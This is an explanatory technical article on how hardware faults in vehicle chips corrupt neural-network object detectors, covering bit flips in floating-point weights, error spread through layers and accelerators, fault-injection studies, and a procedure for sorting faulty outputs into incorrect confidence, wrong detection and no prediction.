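# How hardware faults make object detectors fail in autonomous vehicles: incorrect confidence, wrong detection and no prediction

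## What an object detector reports and what a hardware fault is

An object detector is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that finds the objects in an image, draws a box around each one and assigns it a class such as car or pedestrian. An autonomous vehicle runs its detector many times a second on a chip inside the car and relies largely on the results to respond to other road users. A physical defect or disturbance in the chip, called a hardware fault, can make it store or compute a wrong value. The wrong value often makes no difference, but sometimes it changes the detector's confidence in an object, or makes the detector report a wrong object or miss a real one. Better training does not prevent hardware faults, because the chip can miscalculate even when the network is flawless. Carmakers who follow ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, must plan for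 these faults.

### From candidate boxes to a list of objects

An object detector outputs a list of detections for each camera image. *Validation of Safety Metrics for Object Detectors in Autonomous Driving* (Rønnestad, Ceccarelli and Montecchi, 2024) describes each detection as a bounding box, which is a tight rectangle around the object, a class label and a confidence score. The score runs from 0 to 1 and expresses how strongly the network favours that detection. The network learns to produce this score during training, and a score of 0.62 does not guarantee that 62 in 100 such detections are correct.

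An object detector might report a car ahead with a confidence of 0.95 and a pedestrian near the kerb, smaller and partly in shadow, with a confidence of 0.62. The vehicle's software applies a confidence threshold of 0.50 and discards every detection with a lower score. It keeps both detections, but the car is above the threshold by 0.45 and the pedestrian by only 0.12.

The network's raw output has far more than two entries. *Ultralytics YOLO26* (Jocher, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent member of YOLO, a widely used family of fast detectors, with an output path that produces 8,400 candidate boxes per image. Each candidate consists of four numbers for the box and one score for each class the network is trained to detect. Nearly all candidates cover road, sky or buildings and score close to zero, so the threshold removes them.

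The threshold is a design choice, since lowering it keeps more real objects but also lets in more false ones. *Uncertainty-Aware Post-Detection Framework for Enhanced Fire and Smoke Detection* (2025) describes 0.5 as common practice. Autoware, an open-source driving system, uses lower thresholds. It keeps camera detections that score at least 0.2, according to its *Perception component reference implementation design*, and uses 0.35 for its base detector, which works from lidar (laser ranging).

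After thresholding, several boxes usually still surround the same object. Most detectors remove the duplicates with non-maximum suppression, which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes every other box that overlaps it too much, and repeats with the next highest-scoring box that remains. In a face detection example from the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), 60 detections clear the threshold and suppression reduces them to two, one per face.

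Overlap is usually measured by intersection over union (IoU), the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. Say one candidate for the pedestrian is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, and a second candidate of the same size sits 10 pixels to the right. The boxes share a strip of 30 by 100 pixels, or 3,000, and together they cover 4,000 + 4,000 − 3,000 = 5,000 pixels. Their IoU is 3,000 / 5,000 = 0.6, on a scale where identical boxes get 1 and boxes that do not touch get 0. If the two candidates score 0.62 and 0.55, both clear the threshold of 0.50. Suppression with an IoU limit of 0.3, the textbook's default, then keeps the first and deletes the second. The same rule can delete the box around a real person who is walking close beside another.

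Some newer detectors skip suppression. By default, YOLO26 uses an output branch trained to give one box per object, which returns at most 300 detections. Jocher and colleagues keep the older branch, which needs suppression, as an option because it is usually slightly more accurate. Both branches score their boxes, so both still need a score threshold.

### Between the camera and the brakes

The survey *To New Beginnings* (2025) describes perception in most vehicles as a chain of separate modules. The detector passes its list to the next module, the tracker. Autoware follows this order. Its tracker matches the detections in each new frame to objects it is already tracking, gives each object an identity and estimates its velocity. A prediction module extends the tracks into likely future paths, and the planner works out the vehicle's path around them. A controller then turns the plan into steering,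 acceleration and braking.

An error in the detector's list can travel down this chain. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026) gives the example of a missed vehicle that upsets planning and control and ends in a collision. It can also stop early. A detector of the kind described here looks at each frame afresh, but a tracker has a memory, and Autoware's tracker keeps its track of an object when one detector misses it. Frames also come quickly. Rech (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in Automotive and Aerospace Applications*, puts the requirement for a moving car at 40 or more per second, which leaves at most 25 milliseconds for each. A pedestrian who vanishes for one frame is a much smaller matter than one who stays invisible for two seconds, and which of these happens depends partly on the kind of fault. (In some newer systems a single network handles detection, tracking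 and prediction together, and the list of boxes may never appear as a separate output.)

### Fault, error and failure

Engineers distinguish between faults, errors and failures, which are near synonyms in ordinary speech. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing* (Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, 2004) defines them as links in a causal chain, using definitions that grew out of committee work begun in 1980. A fault is the cause of an error, an error is the part of a system's state that may lead to a failure, and a failure is the event in which the system's service departs from correct service.

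A memory cell in the vehicle's chip that always reads as 1 is a fault. If the cell holds a bit of a network weight that should be 0, the detector works with a wrong weight, which is an error. If the detector leaves a pedestrian out of its list of objects as a result, it has failed. A fault does not always lead to a failure. If the bit should be 1 anyway, the fault is dormant and causes no error. If the program overwrites a wrong value before using it, or redundancy in the system compensates for it, the error does not reach the output.

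Whether an error counts as a failure also depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Missing a pedestrian is a failure of the detector, but for the vehicle it is still an internal error, which the tracker or a second sensor may correct. Errors measured at the detector's output therefore do not necessarily lead to crashes.

### How chips go wrong

A transient fault, or soft error, corrupts a value once and leaves the hardware intact. The standard example is a particle strike, in which a particle produced by cosmic radiation disturbs the charge in a circuit and flips a bit. Suvizi and Venkataramani (2025) also list electromagnetic interference and thermal fluctuations as causes in *Auto-Healer*, and note that one event can flip several bits at once.

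Permanent faults are lasting defects, and researchers often model them as a bit stuck at 0 or 1. Some come from ageing, as the insulating layers inside transistors slowly break down and electric current shifts the metal in the wiring. Others are present from the start, and the factory's tests miss them. Angione, Bernardi and colleagues (2025), in *Special Session*, point out that tests covering 99% of the possible faults in a chip with a billion logic gates still leave about 10 million unchecked. Very few of those will be real defects in any given chip, but the tests would not reveal the ones that are.

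The best field evidence comes from data centres. Dimitris Gizopoulos reports on the blog Computer Architecture Today that large operators have found roughly one processor in 1,000 to produce wrong results without any warning. Better figures are hard to get because, he says, failure rates are valuable trade secrets. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 23 defective graphics processors (GPUs, the type of chip that runs most neural networks) from the clusters of the technology company ByteDance. Only a quarter of the defects showed up in testing before deployment, and 40% appeared after around a year of service. When the researchers replayed the exact workload that had revealed the defect, some chips got it wrong every time and others in as few as one replay in 100 million. A permanent fault can therefore cause errors only occasionally, and a chip that passes its test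 at start-up may still be defective. These GPUs ran at high load around the clock, which cars do not, so the timing of their defects should not be applied to vehicles.

The location of a fault matters as much as its duration. The detector keeps its weights, the numbers the network learned in training, in memory and reuses them for every image. A brief particle strike can therefore flip a bit in a weight and affect every frame until the software reloads the correct value. The chip recomputes intermediate values, which one layer of the network passes to the next, for each image, so a flipped bit there normally harms only one frame.

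Arithmetic units and control logic do not store any part of the network, but every calculation passes through them. A defective multiplier corrupts only the products that expose its defect. Control logic determines which calculations run, when and on what data, so damage there spreads further. According to Rech, a bit flip in a register probably corrupts one point in an intermediate image, while a flip in a GPU's scheduler can alter thousands of parallel operations. *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (Tung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same contrast in simulations of stuck bits in a data-centre GPU. Faults in control logic often corrupted 20 to 75% of the output of the affected processor block, while faults in arithmetic units typically corrupted much less. However, arithmetic units take up most of the chip's area, so most faults occur there.

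### Masked, silent and detected

A hardware fault can affect a running program in several ways. If the output is the same as it would have been without the fault, the fault is masked. If the output is wrong and no error is detected, the result is a silent data corruption (SDC). If the fault is detected but the system cannot correct it, the result is a detected unrecoverable error (DUE). Protective circuits can also detect and correct the wrong value, as error-correcting memory does for single flipped bits.

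Researchers define these categories slightly differently. *Fault-Aware Design and Training to Enhance DNNs Reliability with Zero-Overhead* (2022) counts crashes and reboots as DUEs, Zheng and colleagues list crashes separately, and Tung and colleagues list hangs separately, defining them as runs that take more than twice the normal time. For a vehicle, the broad definition of a DUE is the useful one, because the rest of the system can react to a crash, a hang or an invalid number in the output, but not to an SDC. SDCs are also common. In the simulations by Tung and colleagues, about 25,000 runs ended in silent corruption and about 28,000 in a DUE or a hang, so nearly half of the faults that did any harm gave no sign of an error. Their test programs were short arithmetic routines, and the split for a complete detector may well differ.

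A detector's output can be wrong to very different degrees. A fault that lowers a pedestrian's score from 0.62 to 0.61 causes an SDC in the strict sense, and so does a fault that makes the pedestrian disappear from the output. *Fault-Aware Design and Training* points out that many SDCs in neural networks still allow a correct detection. The number of SDCs recorded also depends on whether one compares the network's raw outputs or the final lists of detections. If a fault raises the score of a patch of sky from 0.03 to 0.04, the raw output is corrupted, but the threshold discards that candidate either way, so the fault counts as an SDC in the first comparison and as masked in the second.

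### Fault injection and the fault-free run

Natural faults are too rare to study by waiting for them, so researchers cause them on purpose, a method called fault injection. In *Reliability of Deep Neural Networks*, Ruospo, Pappalardo and colleagues (2025) first ran a fault-free small version of YOLO on a set of images and stored the results, which they call the golden prediction. They then forced one bit of one weight to 0 or to 1, ran the same images again and compared the two sets of results. They restored the bit before moving on to the next.

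Trying every bit is out of the question. The largest layer of that network has 4.7 million weights of 32 bits each, and each bit can stick in two ways, which makes 302 million possible faults. A run took about 0.2 seconds per image and the team used seven images, so this layer alone would have kept one machine busy for some 13 years. They drew a random sample instead, with a standard formula for its size:

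n = N / (1 + e² (N − 1) / (t² p (1 − p)))

N is the number of possible faults, e is the margin of error, t is a constant that equals 1.96 for 95% confidence, and p is the expected share of faults that cause a failure. Ruospo and colleagues set p to 0.5 because nobody knows it beforehand. With a margin of 1%, the formula gives 9,604 faults for the largest layer, which take less than four hours of computing. The margin covers only the sampling of faults, not the choice of images. Seven images are a very small sample of what a car meets on the road, and Ruospo and colleagues found that the results varied with the image.

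Injecting faults in software is quick, but it reaches only those parts of the chip that a program can address. *FaultGene* (2026), for instance, describes a test bench that flips bits in the registers of processors running a complete driving system and lets the errors spread through later computations. Such tools cannot reach a GPU's scheduler, as Rech notes. Simulating the circuit can reach every part of the chip but is extremely slow. Placing a real chip in a particle beam gives the most realistic error rates, but nobody can trace how a given fault spread through the chip.

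All these methods compare the faulty output with that of a fault-free run. Ordinary grading instead compares a detector's output with the true scene, as labelled by hand, and counts the objects found, the false alarms and the misses. The two comparisons can disagree. Suppose the detector misses a cyclist even on healthy hardware. If the faulty run misses the cyclist too, fault injection records no change, even though the miss is dangerous. If the fault pushes the cyclist's score over the threshold, fault injection records a deviation, even though the output is now closer to the truth. Researchers accept this because they want to isolate the effect of the hardware fault, and the fault-free run already contains all of the network's own mistakes. The method requires two fault-free runs on the same image to agree. Parallel chips do not always add numbers in the same order, and the resulting tiny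 rounding differences can look like faults unless the experimenter fixes the order or allows a small tolerance.

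## How a corrupted bit changes a detection

Take a network weight of 0.5, stored as a 32-bit floating-point number. One bit holds the sign s, eight bits hold an exponent e and the other 23 hold a fraction f:

value = (−1)^s × 2^(e − 127) × (1 + f / 2²³)

For a weight of 0.5, the sign and the fraction are 0 and the exponent is 126, or 01111110 in binary. If a particle flips the last bit of the fraction, the weight changes by about 6 × 10⁻⁸, which is far too little to matter. If the same physical event flips the top bit of the exponent instead, the exponent jumps to 254 and the weight becomes 2¹²⁷, about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

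### Why exponent bits dominate

The effects of flipping the other bits fall in between. Flipping the sign gives −0.5, flipping the top fraction bit gives 0.75, and flipping the lowest exponent bit doubles the weight to 1. The six exponent bits in the middle are already 1, and flipping the highest of them shrinks the weight to about 3 × 10⁻²⁰, practically zero. Losing a single weight usually does little harm to a network. The top exponent bit is more dangerous because it is 0 in every number smaller than 2 in size, which includes nearly all weights, so flipping it can only make the number enormous. For a weight between 1 and 2, the flip sets all eight exponent bits to 1. The format reserves that pattern for infinity and for not-a-number (NaN), the marker for an undefined result such as 0 divided by 0.

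In *Understanding Error Propagation in Deep-Learning Neural Networks Accelerators and Applications*, Li, Hari and colleagues flipped random bits in a simulated accelerator, a chip specialised for neural networks, while it ran image classifiers. Flips in the high exponent bits were likely to change the classification, while flips in the fraction and sign bits were not. Flips from 0 to 1 did more harm than flips from 1 to 0. Object detectors behave the same way. In *Hardware faults that matter*, Qutub, Geissler and colleagues (2022) found that flipping fraction bits had no relevant effect on three widely used detectors (YOLOv3, RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN), and Ruospo and colleagues traced the unsafe outcomes in their small YOLO detector to exponent bits.

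The same pattern holds for permanent faults. In *Algorithmic Strategies for Sustainable Reuse of Neural Network Accelerators with Permanent Faults*, Ait Alama, Sakpal and colleagues (2024) simulated single stuck bits in accelerators running image classifiers. Exponent bits stuck at 1 did the most damage. Exponent bits stuck at 0 usually raised the error rate by less than 1% in relative terms, which the team attributes to the top exponent bits of normalised values already being 0.

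How often each bit is corrupted depends on whether the fault is in memory or arithmetic. A particle that strikes a memory chip is about as likely to hit one bit as another. In simulations of stuck bits in GPU logic by Tung and colleagues, exponent bits were the least affected because the circuits that compute them are simpler. About half of all corrupted values became zero, and only 1% became infinite or NaN. Among the rest, fewer than 40% had a single flipped bit. Flipping one random bit at a time therefore models a memory upset fairly well but a worn-out multiplier poorly.

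### What smaller number formats change

Chips in vehicles often store weights in 16 or 8 bits to save memory and time. The table shows what happens to the same weight of 0.5 in four formats. The integer row assumes each integer step represents 1/128.

| Format | Exponent bits | Fraction bits | 0.5 after a flip of the top exponent bit (integer: top bit) | Change from a flip of the lowest bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
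| float32 | 8 | 23 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.00000006 |
| bfloat16 | 8 | 7 | 1.7 × 10³⁸ | 0.004 |
| float16 | 5 | 10 | 32,768 | 0.0005 |
| 8-bit integer | none | none | −0.5 | 0.008 |

The bfloat16 format keeps the full exponent of float32, so a flipped bit can change a value just as drastically. The float16 format limits how large a corrupted value can get, but it also has fewer harmless bits, so a random flip is more likely to matter. Experiments disagree on which effect is larger. For one classifier, Li and colleagues found that 1.62% of faults changed the result in float32 and only 0.28% in float16. Fernandes dos Santos, Kritikakou and colleagues (2022), in *Characterizing a Neutron-Induced Fault Model for Deep Neural Networks*, flipped single bits in the results of GPU instructions while YOLOv3 was running, and the errors reached the output in 9.3% of cases with float16 and 2.9% with float32.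 The experiments used different networks and injected faults in different places, so neither result establishes which format is safer for a given car.

8-bit integer weights are safer against random flips than floating-point weights because a flip cannot push them outside their small range. A format's range matters more than its number of bits. Li and colleagues report that a 32-bit format with 21 bits for the integer part had 260 times the corruption rate of one with only 5. (Their summary calls these exponent bits, but the formats in their methods are fixed-point, which have no exponent.) An 8-bit network still adds up its products in 32-bit integers, where a flip in a high bit changes the sum greatly, but the chip normally caps the sum at the largest value that fits when converting it back to 8 bits. Some safeguards add the same kind of clipping to floating-point networks. Integer networks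 can still fail. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) cites an attack that made an 8-bit classifier malfunction by flipping 13 carefully chosen bits out of 93 million, a combination that random faults are very unlikely to produce.

### Through the layers

A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights, called filters, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the input values underneath and adds up the products. Suppose a layer has 32 filters of 108 weights each. Its output then has 32 channels, one per filter. Each channel is a map of where a certain feature occurs, and each value in the map is a sum of 108 products.

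If the weight of 0.5 multiplies an input of 0.8, it contributes 0.4 to the sum. Flipping the weight's top fraction bit raises this to 0.6, an error of 0.2 that may barely affect the sum, which includes 107 other products. Flipping the top exponent bit instead raises the contribution to about 1.4 × 10³⁸. A 32-bit number keeps only about seven significant digits, so adding the other products no longer changes the sum, and the filter's measurement at that position is lost. If the input is exactly 0, the product is still 0, so the flip has no effect.

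The network then applies an activation function. The simplest, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive ones unchanged, so it turns a huge negative error into 0 but lets a huge positive one through. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe an earlier study of image classifiers that found this asymmetry. Spikes in positive weights did more harm, but activation functions with negative outputs made negative weights vulnerable too. YOLOv3 uses such a function, which multiplies negative numbers by 0.1.

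Batch normalisation, which YOLO detectors usually use to keep values in a standard range, does not repair the damage. It subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation, both computed during training and fixed afterwards. An error of 10³⁸ divided by a stored deviation of 2 is still 5 × 10³⁷. The study that Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues describe found batch normalisation ineffective against such errors. Some older classifiers use local response normalisation, which divides each value by a quantity computed from its neighbours in the same image, so an enormous value largely cancels itself. Li and colleagues credit it with damping large errors in two of their networks.

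Pooling layers shrink a map by replacing each small block of values, often 2 by 2, with a single number. Max pooling keeps the largest value in the block, so it usually drops a value that a fault has set to 0 and always keeps one that a fault has made huge. Average pooling over a 2 by 2 block cuts an isolated error to a quarter of its size, which helps with an error of 0.2 but not with one of 10³⁸.

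Large errors are thus more likely than small ones to affect the output. When Li and colleagues compared intermediate values before and after a fault, more than 80% of the faults that caused a large deviation also changed the classification. Errors that set a result to zero are fairly harmless. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues set one result to zero in each of 32 parallel GPU threads at once, and in float32 the error reached YOLOv3's output in only 4% of cases.

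The largest errors can exceed the range of the 32-bit format, which ends at about 3.4 × 10³⁸. Multiplying the corrupted weight by an input of just 2 produces infinity. The next layer multiplies that infinity by positive and negative weights, and adding the resulting positive and negative infinities gives NaN ("not a number"). Any sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so within a few layers these undefined values can fill the whole output. A NaN score fails any comparison, including the test for being above 0.50. Software that doesn't check for NaN will therefore discard the candidate, and the resulting list looks like that of an empty road. Qutub and colleagues count infinities and NaNs as detected errors because a simple check finds them, but this is fair only for a system that runs the check.

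The depth of the faulty layer also matters, but its effect varies between networks and studies. Li and colleagues found that faults in later layers were more likely to change the result in two of the classifiers they tested, both of which used local response normalisation. A third network without it had roughly the same risk at every depth. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a study of deliberate attacks on networks with integer weights, in which the early layers were the most sensitive. An error in an early layer has more chances to fade, but it can also affect every later layer.

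### One register, many wrong values

A neural network chip fetches each number from memory once and then reuses it as often as possible, because fetching is slow and uses energy. This reuse spreads errors, since one corrupted number can enter many calculations. The clearest case is the systolic array, a grid of small cells that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running sum. In the design that Ait Alama and colleagues simulated, each cell holds one weight, input values move through the grid from left to right, and running sums move from top to bottom. The results form a table with a row for each position in the image and a column for each channel.

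The same corrupted number can do different damage depending on which wire or register the fault is in. A stuck bit in a cell's weight register corrupts that cell's contribution to every sum passing through it, so the errors fill one column of the results. A stuck bit in the link that carries inputs to the right affects all the cells further along, so the errors fill a block of neighbouring columns. A particle strike that corrupts an input for a single step spoils only part of one row, and one that corrupts a running sum spoils a single result.

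The chip's design also changes the pattern of corrupted values. In *Characterizing Soft-Error Resiliency in Arm's Ethos-U55 Embedded Machine Learning Accelerator*, Tyagi, Jeyapaul and colleagues (2024) injected more than two million faults for each of three networks into a detailed model of a commercial chip. The chip comes in versions with 32 to 256 multipliers, and each version splits the work differently, which changes how many values one fault corrupts and where they lie. The unit that steers data to the multipliers and the unit that unpacks the weights were among the most sensitive parts. None of the three networks was an object detector, because the chip does not support traditional ones.

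GPUs spread errors in a similar way. Fernandes dos Santos and colleagues placed GPUs in neutron beams and examined the results of matrix multiplication, which makes up 70 to 86% of the operations in the networks they tested. A single particle usually corrupted more than one value. The corrupted values lay along a row or column of the result, filled a rectangle, or were scattered. The rectangles came from faults in the scheduling or execution of many threads at once, and the team considers them potentially the most severe errors for neural networks. Flipping one bit in software never produced a rectangle. When the team injected a mixture of single and multiple errors into YOLOv3, the share of faults that changed its detections was close to the share measured in the beam. Injecting only single bit flips had underestimated that share by a factor of 3.5 in float16 and 8.7 in float32.

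The simple model fits permanent GPU faults even less well, because the same circuit serves many purposes. Guerrero-Balaguera, Rodriguez Condia and Sonza Reorda (2025), in *Effective Fault Effects Evaluation for Permanent Faults in GPUs executing DNNs*, note that a GPU core handles memory access and thread management as well as the network's arithmetic. They modelled more than 160,000 permanent faults across ten networks, three of them versions of YOLOv3. Faults in the integer multiply-and-add operation reduced accuracy by up to 80%, compared with 20% for the floating-point version. A likely reason is that GPUs use integer arithmetic to calculate memory addresses, so a fault can make the GPU read the wrong number even when the network's weights are correct. Experiments that corrupt only the weights don't reproduce this kind of damage.

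### Error patterns and the FIERA thesis

Circuit simulation is so slow that researchers instead apply the error patterns directly to the network's numbers. Munir (2026) does this with a tool called FIERA in *Reliability Analysis techniques for Deep Learning-Based Automotive Perception*, a master's thesis from the Politecnico di Torino. The test network is YOLOP, which detects objects, marks the drivable area and traces lane lines in one pass.

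FIERA lays out the weights of a layer as a table with one row per filter, so a layer with 32 filters of 108 weights becomes a table of 32 rows and 108 columns. It then corrupts the table in one of five patterns:

- Single Point changes one weight.
- Row changes a stretch of weights within one filter.
- Column changes the same weight position in several filters.
- Bullet Wake leaves a sparse diagonal trail across the table.
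- Shattered Glass damages a dense cluster of neighbouring rows and columns.

For each pattern, Munir drew 385 random combinations of layer, error size and random seed, and tested them on videos of five driving scenes. The spread-out patterns did the most harm. A run counted as a detection failure if fewer than 90% of the fault-free boxes still had a match, meaning a box with an IoU of at least 0.5. Averaged over the five scenes, 3.7% of the Bullet Wake runs and 3.2% of the Shattered Glass runs failed. No Single Point or Row runs failed, and only one of the 1,925 Column runs did. The abstract lists Row among the more harmful patterns, but in the results it did less damage than Single Point. Munir's combined failure rates also need caution, because Bullet Wake pushed the lane-line overlap past its limit in 73 runs of the city scene, yet the thesis counts only 42 runs in which any measure failed.

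Which layer the errors hit mattered as much as their pattern. In the city scene, all 22 detection failures under Bullet Wake came from errors in the first nine layers, whose output feeds all three tasks. By contrast, in 8 of 16 runs with the two most harmful patterns, corrupting the weights for medium-sized or large objects in the last layer of the detection branch shifted the boxes enough to lower their mean IoU with the fault-free boxes below 0.9. Nearly all the boxes could still be matched to fault-free ones.

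In Munir's thesis, the mean drop in confidence never exceeded the limit of 0.15, under any pattern in any scene. The thesis concludes that confidence is the weakest sign of corrupted weights, but this conclusion depends heavily on how Munir measured confidence. The mean covers only objects that still have a matching box, so a pedestrian whose score falls from 0.62 to 0.45 drops out of the detection list and is not counted. The mean can also hide a large drop in a single object. If one object in ten loses 0.40 and the other nine stay the same, the mean drop is 0.04. Increases in some scores also offset decreases in others.

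The errors were also mild. FIERA can flip bits, but the main experiments added random noise scaled to the normal spread of the layer's weights, and such noise never comes near 10³⁸. The results therefore describe moderate errors in stored weights. They don't show how an exponent flip affects the scores, or whether these shapes, which earlier work observed in computed results, also occur in stored weights.

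### From the last layer to the list of objects

The last layer produces the numbers that become the list of detections. For each candidate, YOLOv3 computes four values for the box, one for objectness (whether there is an object) and one for each class. The confidence score is the objectness multiplied by the class probability. Newer detectors such as YOLO26 drop objectness and use only the class scores. The effects described next are deduced from this arithmetic, not measured.

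Raw scores can be any number, and the detector squeezes them into the range from 0 to 1 with the sigmoid function:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here e is the constant 2.718 and x is the raw value. In a detector without objectness, the pedestrian's score of 0.62 corresponds to a raw value of 0.49 and the car's 0.95 to 2.94. If a fault lowers both raw values by 0.3, the pedestrian's score falls to 0.55 and the car's to 0.93, so both stay in the list with lower confidence. If the fault lowers them by 0.6, the car still scores 0.91, but the pedestrian's score falls to 0.47, below the threshold of 0.50, and the detector removes the pedestrian from the list. The same error can change the confidence of one object and delete another, depending on how close each was to the threshold.

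An error that raises a score can create a false object. A patch of sky with a score of 0.03 has a raw value of about −3.5, so an error slightly larger than 3.5 lifts it over the threshold. A very large positive error gives a score of exactly 1, which makes the detector more confident in the false object than in any real one. An error in a single class value may raise the cyclist score above the pedestrian score, so that the detector reports the right location with the wrong label. An error in objectness doesn't change the label, because it scales all of that candidate's class scores equally.

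Errors in the box values don't change the confidence score. YOLOv3 computes a box's width by multiplying a preset width by e^t, where t is the raw value. An error that adds 0.69 to t doubles the width. If the box keeps its centre, the pedestrian's box grows from 40 to 80 pixels across and its IoU with the correct box drops to 0.5. The detector still reports a pedestrian with a confidence of 0.62, but the box now covers part of the next lane. A fault may also push two boxes close enough together that non-maximum suppression deletes one of them.

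Data reuse determines how many candidate detections a fault affects. Each channel of the last layer holds one kind of value for every position in the image. A fault that corrupts a whole column of results may raise the car score everywhere and produce many false cars, or lower objectness everywhere and remove most detections. A fault that corrupts a row makes the box, objectness and class scores wrong, but at only one position. Qutub and colleagues show that a single flipped bit in an intermediate value can create false objects or remove real detections. In one image, YOLOv3 reports several nonexistent objects directly in front of the car, and in another, Faster R-CNN loses every object it had found.

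### Weights and intermediate values

A wrong weight can affect more of the image than a wrong intermediate value. A filter uses each of its weights at every position, so one wrong weight can disturb an entire channel. A wrong intermediate value starts at one position, and successive layers with 3 by 3 filters spread it to 9, 25 and then 49 positions. If this error is moderate and arises late in the network, it may affect only a single object. Qutub and colleagues cite an earlier finding that image classifiers tolerate faults in intermediate values about 50 times better than faults in weights.

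A corrupted weight also lasts longer than a corrupted intermediate value, because it stays until the software reloads it. If the software loads the weights only when the car starts, a flip at the beginning of a half-hour drive affects 72,000 frames at 40 frames per second. The error lasts this long only if the flip is in the copy that the chip rereads for every image. If the flip is in a temporary copy in a buffer beside the multipliers, the next load overwrites it, and the error may be gone before the following frame.

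A lasting weight error can cause different mistakes in different frames because the inputs change as the vehicle moves. The corrupted weight may multiply zeros in one frame and large values in the next. A pedestrian detected with a confidence of 0.62 may therefore drop out of the detection list in some frames and return in others, while a car at 0.95 stays in it throughout.

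## How the three failure classes are defined

A fault that lowers the pedestrian's score from 0.62 to 0.55 leaves the pedestrian in the list of detections, while a fault that lowers it to 0.47 does not. Failure counts mean little unless everyone sorts such outputs the same way. Three classes cover the ways in which a fault can change the list:

- **Incorrect confidence:** the detector still reports the object with the same class and in the same place, but the score differs from the fault-free run by more than a set limit.
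- **Wrong detection:** the detector reports the object with a different class or in a different place, or reports an object that is not in the fault-free list.
- **No prediction:** the detector reports nothing for an object that it found in the fault-free run.

These names are plain descriptions, not established terms. Research on hardware faults has no common vocabulary for a detector's mistakes, and Qutub and colleagues note that results are hard to compare because each team defines failure differently. Many engineers use a broader term. In *The ZuSE-KI-Mobil AI Accelerator SoC*, for example, Kempf, Hoefer and colleagues (2023) write only of false or incorrect predictions. They describe a chip for cars and drones that German universities and companies, including BMW, are developing. The broader term is enough for them because they want to find the layers where a fault is most likely to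 spoil the result, so that the chip can compute those layers twice.

### Sorting a faulty output

The experimenter applies the same confidence threshold and suppression to both runs, and fixes three limits in advance. The first is the smallest IoU at which two boxes can still belong to the same object (0.1 in the procedure below). The second is the smallest IoU at which the location counts as correct (0.5), and the third is the largest change in score that counts as negligible (0.05). Qutub and colleagues also use 0.5 for location. The other two values are choices, and others would work as long as the experimenter states them.

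1. Check that the run finished and returned valid numbers. If it crashed, hung or raised an error, record a DUE and stop.
2. Compute the IoU of every fault-free box with every faulty box, whatever their classes. Pair the two boxes with the highest IoU, set them aside, and repeat until no remaining pair reaches 0.1. In a tie, prefer the pair whose classes agree.
3. Record *no prediction* for each fault-free box without a partner.
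4. Record *wrong detection* for each pair whose classes differ.
5. Record *wrong detection* for each pair whose classes agree but whose IoU is below 0.5.
6. Record *wrong detection* for each faulty box without a partner.
7. Compare the scores of the remaining pairs. Record *incorrect confidence* if they differ by more than 0.05 in either direction.

A pair that passes every check counts as unchanged if the two detections are identical and as a small deviation otherwise. Each fault-free object gets one result, and each extra box adds another. The score check comes last because scores are comparable only when both boxes describe the same thing. For example, a score of 0.62 for a cyclist doesn't measure how confident the detector still is in the pedestrian.

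The table applies the procedure to the scene with a car at 0.95 and a pedestrian at 0.62, with a threshold of 0.50.

| Faulty output | Car | Pedestrian | Extra box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car 0.95, pedestrian 0.61 | unchanged | small deviation | none |
| Car 0.93, pedestrian 0.55 | small deviation | incorrect confidence | none |
| Car 0.91, no pedestrian | small deviation | no prediction | none |
| Car 0.95, cyclist 0.62 in the pedestrian's box | unchanged | wrong detection (class) | none |
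| Car 0.95, pedestrian 0.62 with the box 20 pixels to the right | unchanged | wrong detection (place) | none |
| Car 0.95, pedestrian 0.62, second car at 1.00 in the sky | unchanged | unchanged | wrong detection |
| Empty list | no prediction | no prediction | none |

A rise in the score also counts as incorrect confidence. If the fault raises the pedestrian's score from 0.62 to 0.90, the result belongs to this class even though the pedestrian is there.

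### Masked, safe and unsafe faults

Ruospo and colleagues use a different scheme, which they first applied to a classifier that names one handwritten digit per image. They call a fault "masked" if the output does not change and "observed" if it does. An observed fault is safe if the score of the top-ranked digit changes by less than 5%, and unsafe if the score changes by more than 5% or a different digit ranks first. "Safe" here means only that the output changed little, not that a vehicle would behave safely.

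They measure the change relative to the fault-free result, so the 5% is most naturally read as 5% of the original score. A score of 0.95 can then change by almost 0.05, but a score of 0.62 by only about 0.03. A fall from 0.62 to 0.58 exceeds a relative limit of 5% but not an absolute limit of 0.05. Other limits are in use, such as the 10% and 20% that Li and colleagues applied to classifiers.

A detector can find several cars in one image, so a rule about a single top-ranked answer does not fit it. For yolov3-tiny, the small YOLO version in their experiments, Ruospo and colleagues wrote a new definition of an unsafe fault. The fault is unsafe if

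- the number of detected objects changes,
- the number stays the same but the labels change, or
- the location of the top-ranked object, meaning its box, changes by more than 5%.

They kept the definitions of masked and safe. In their example, the fault-free network finds four objects, including a bicycle and a car. A faulty run is safe if it finds all four with slightly shifted boxes, and unsafe if it finds only the bicycle and the car.

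The new definition of unsafe has no confidence limit, so some faults are neither safe nor unsafe. Suppose a fault lowers the car's confidence from 0.95 to 0.70 but leaves the count, the labels and the boxes the same. The fault is not unsafe, but it is not safe either, because the top-ranked score has changed by 26%. The published results give only the share of unsafe faults, so readers can't tell how many runs fell into neither class. If the car's confidence drops further, to 0.60, the pedestrian at 0.62 becomes the top-ranked object. Read literally, the rule then makes the fault unsafe because the top-ranked box is in a different place, even though no box has moved.

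The rule can also miss changes to objects ranked below the first. If the car keeps its score of 0.95 and the pedestrian's score falls from 0.62 to 0.51, the fault counts as safe, because the rule checks only the top-ranked score. The fault also counts as safe if the pedestrian's box moves into the next lane. So does a fault that deletes the pedestrian and creates a false one in the sky, because the list still contains one car and one pedestrian and the car has not moved. The rule compares totals and does not match individual boxes, which is why the sorting procedure begins with matching.

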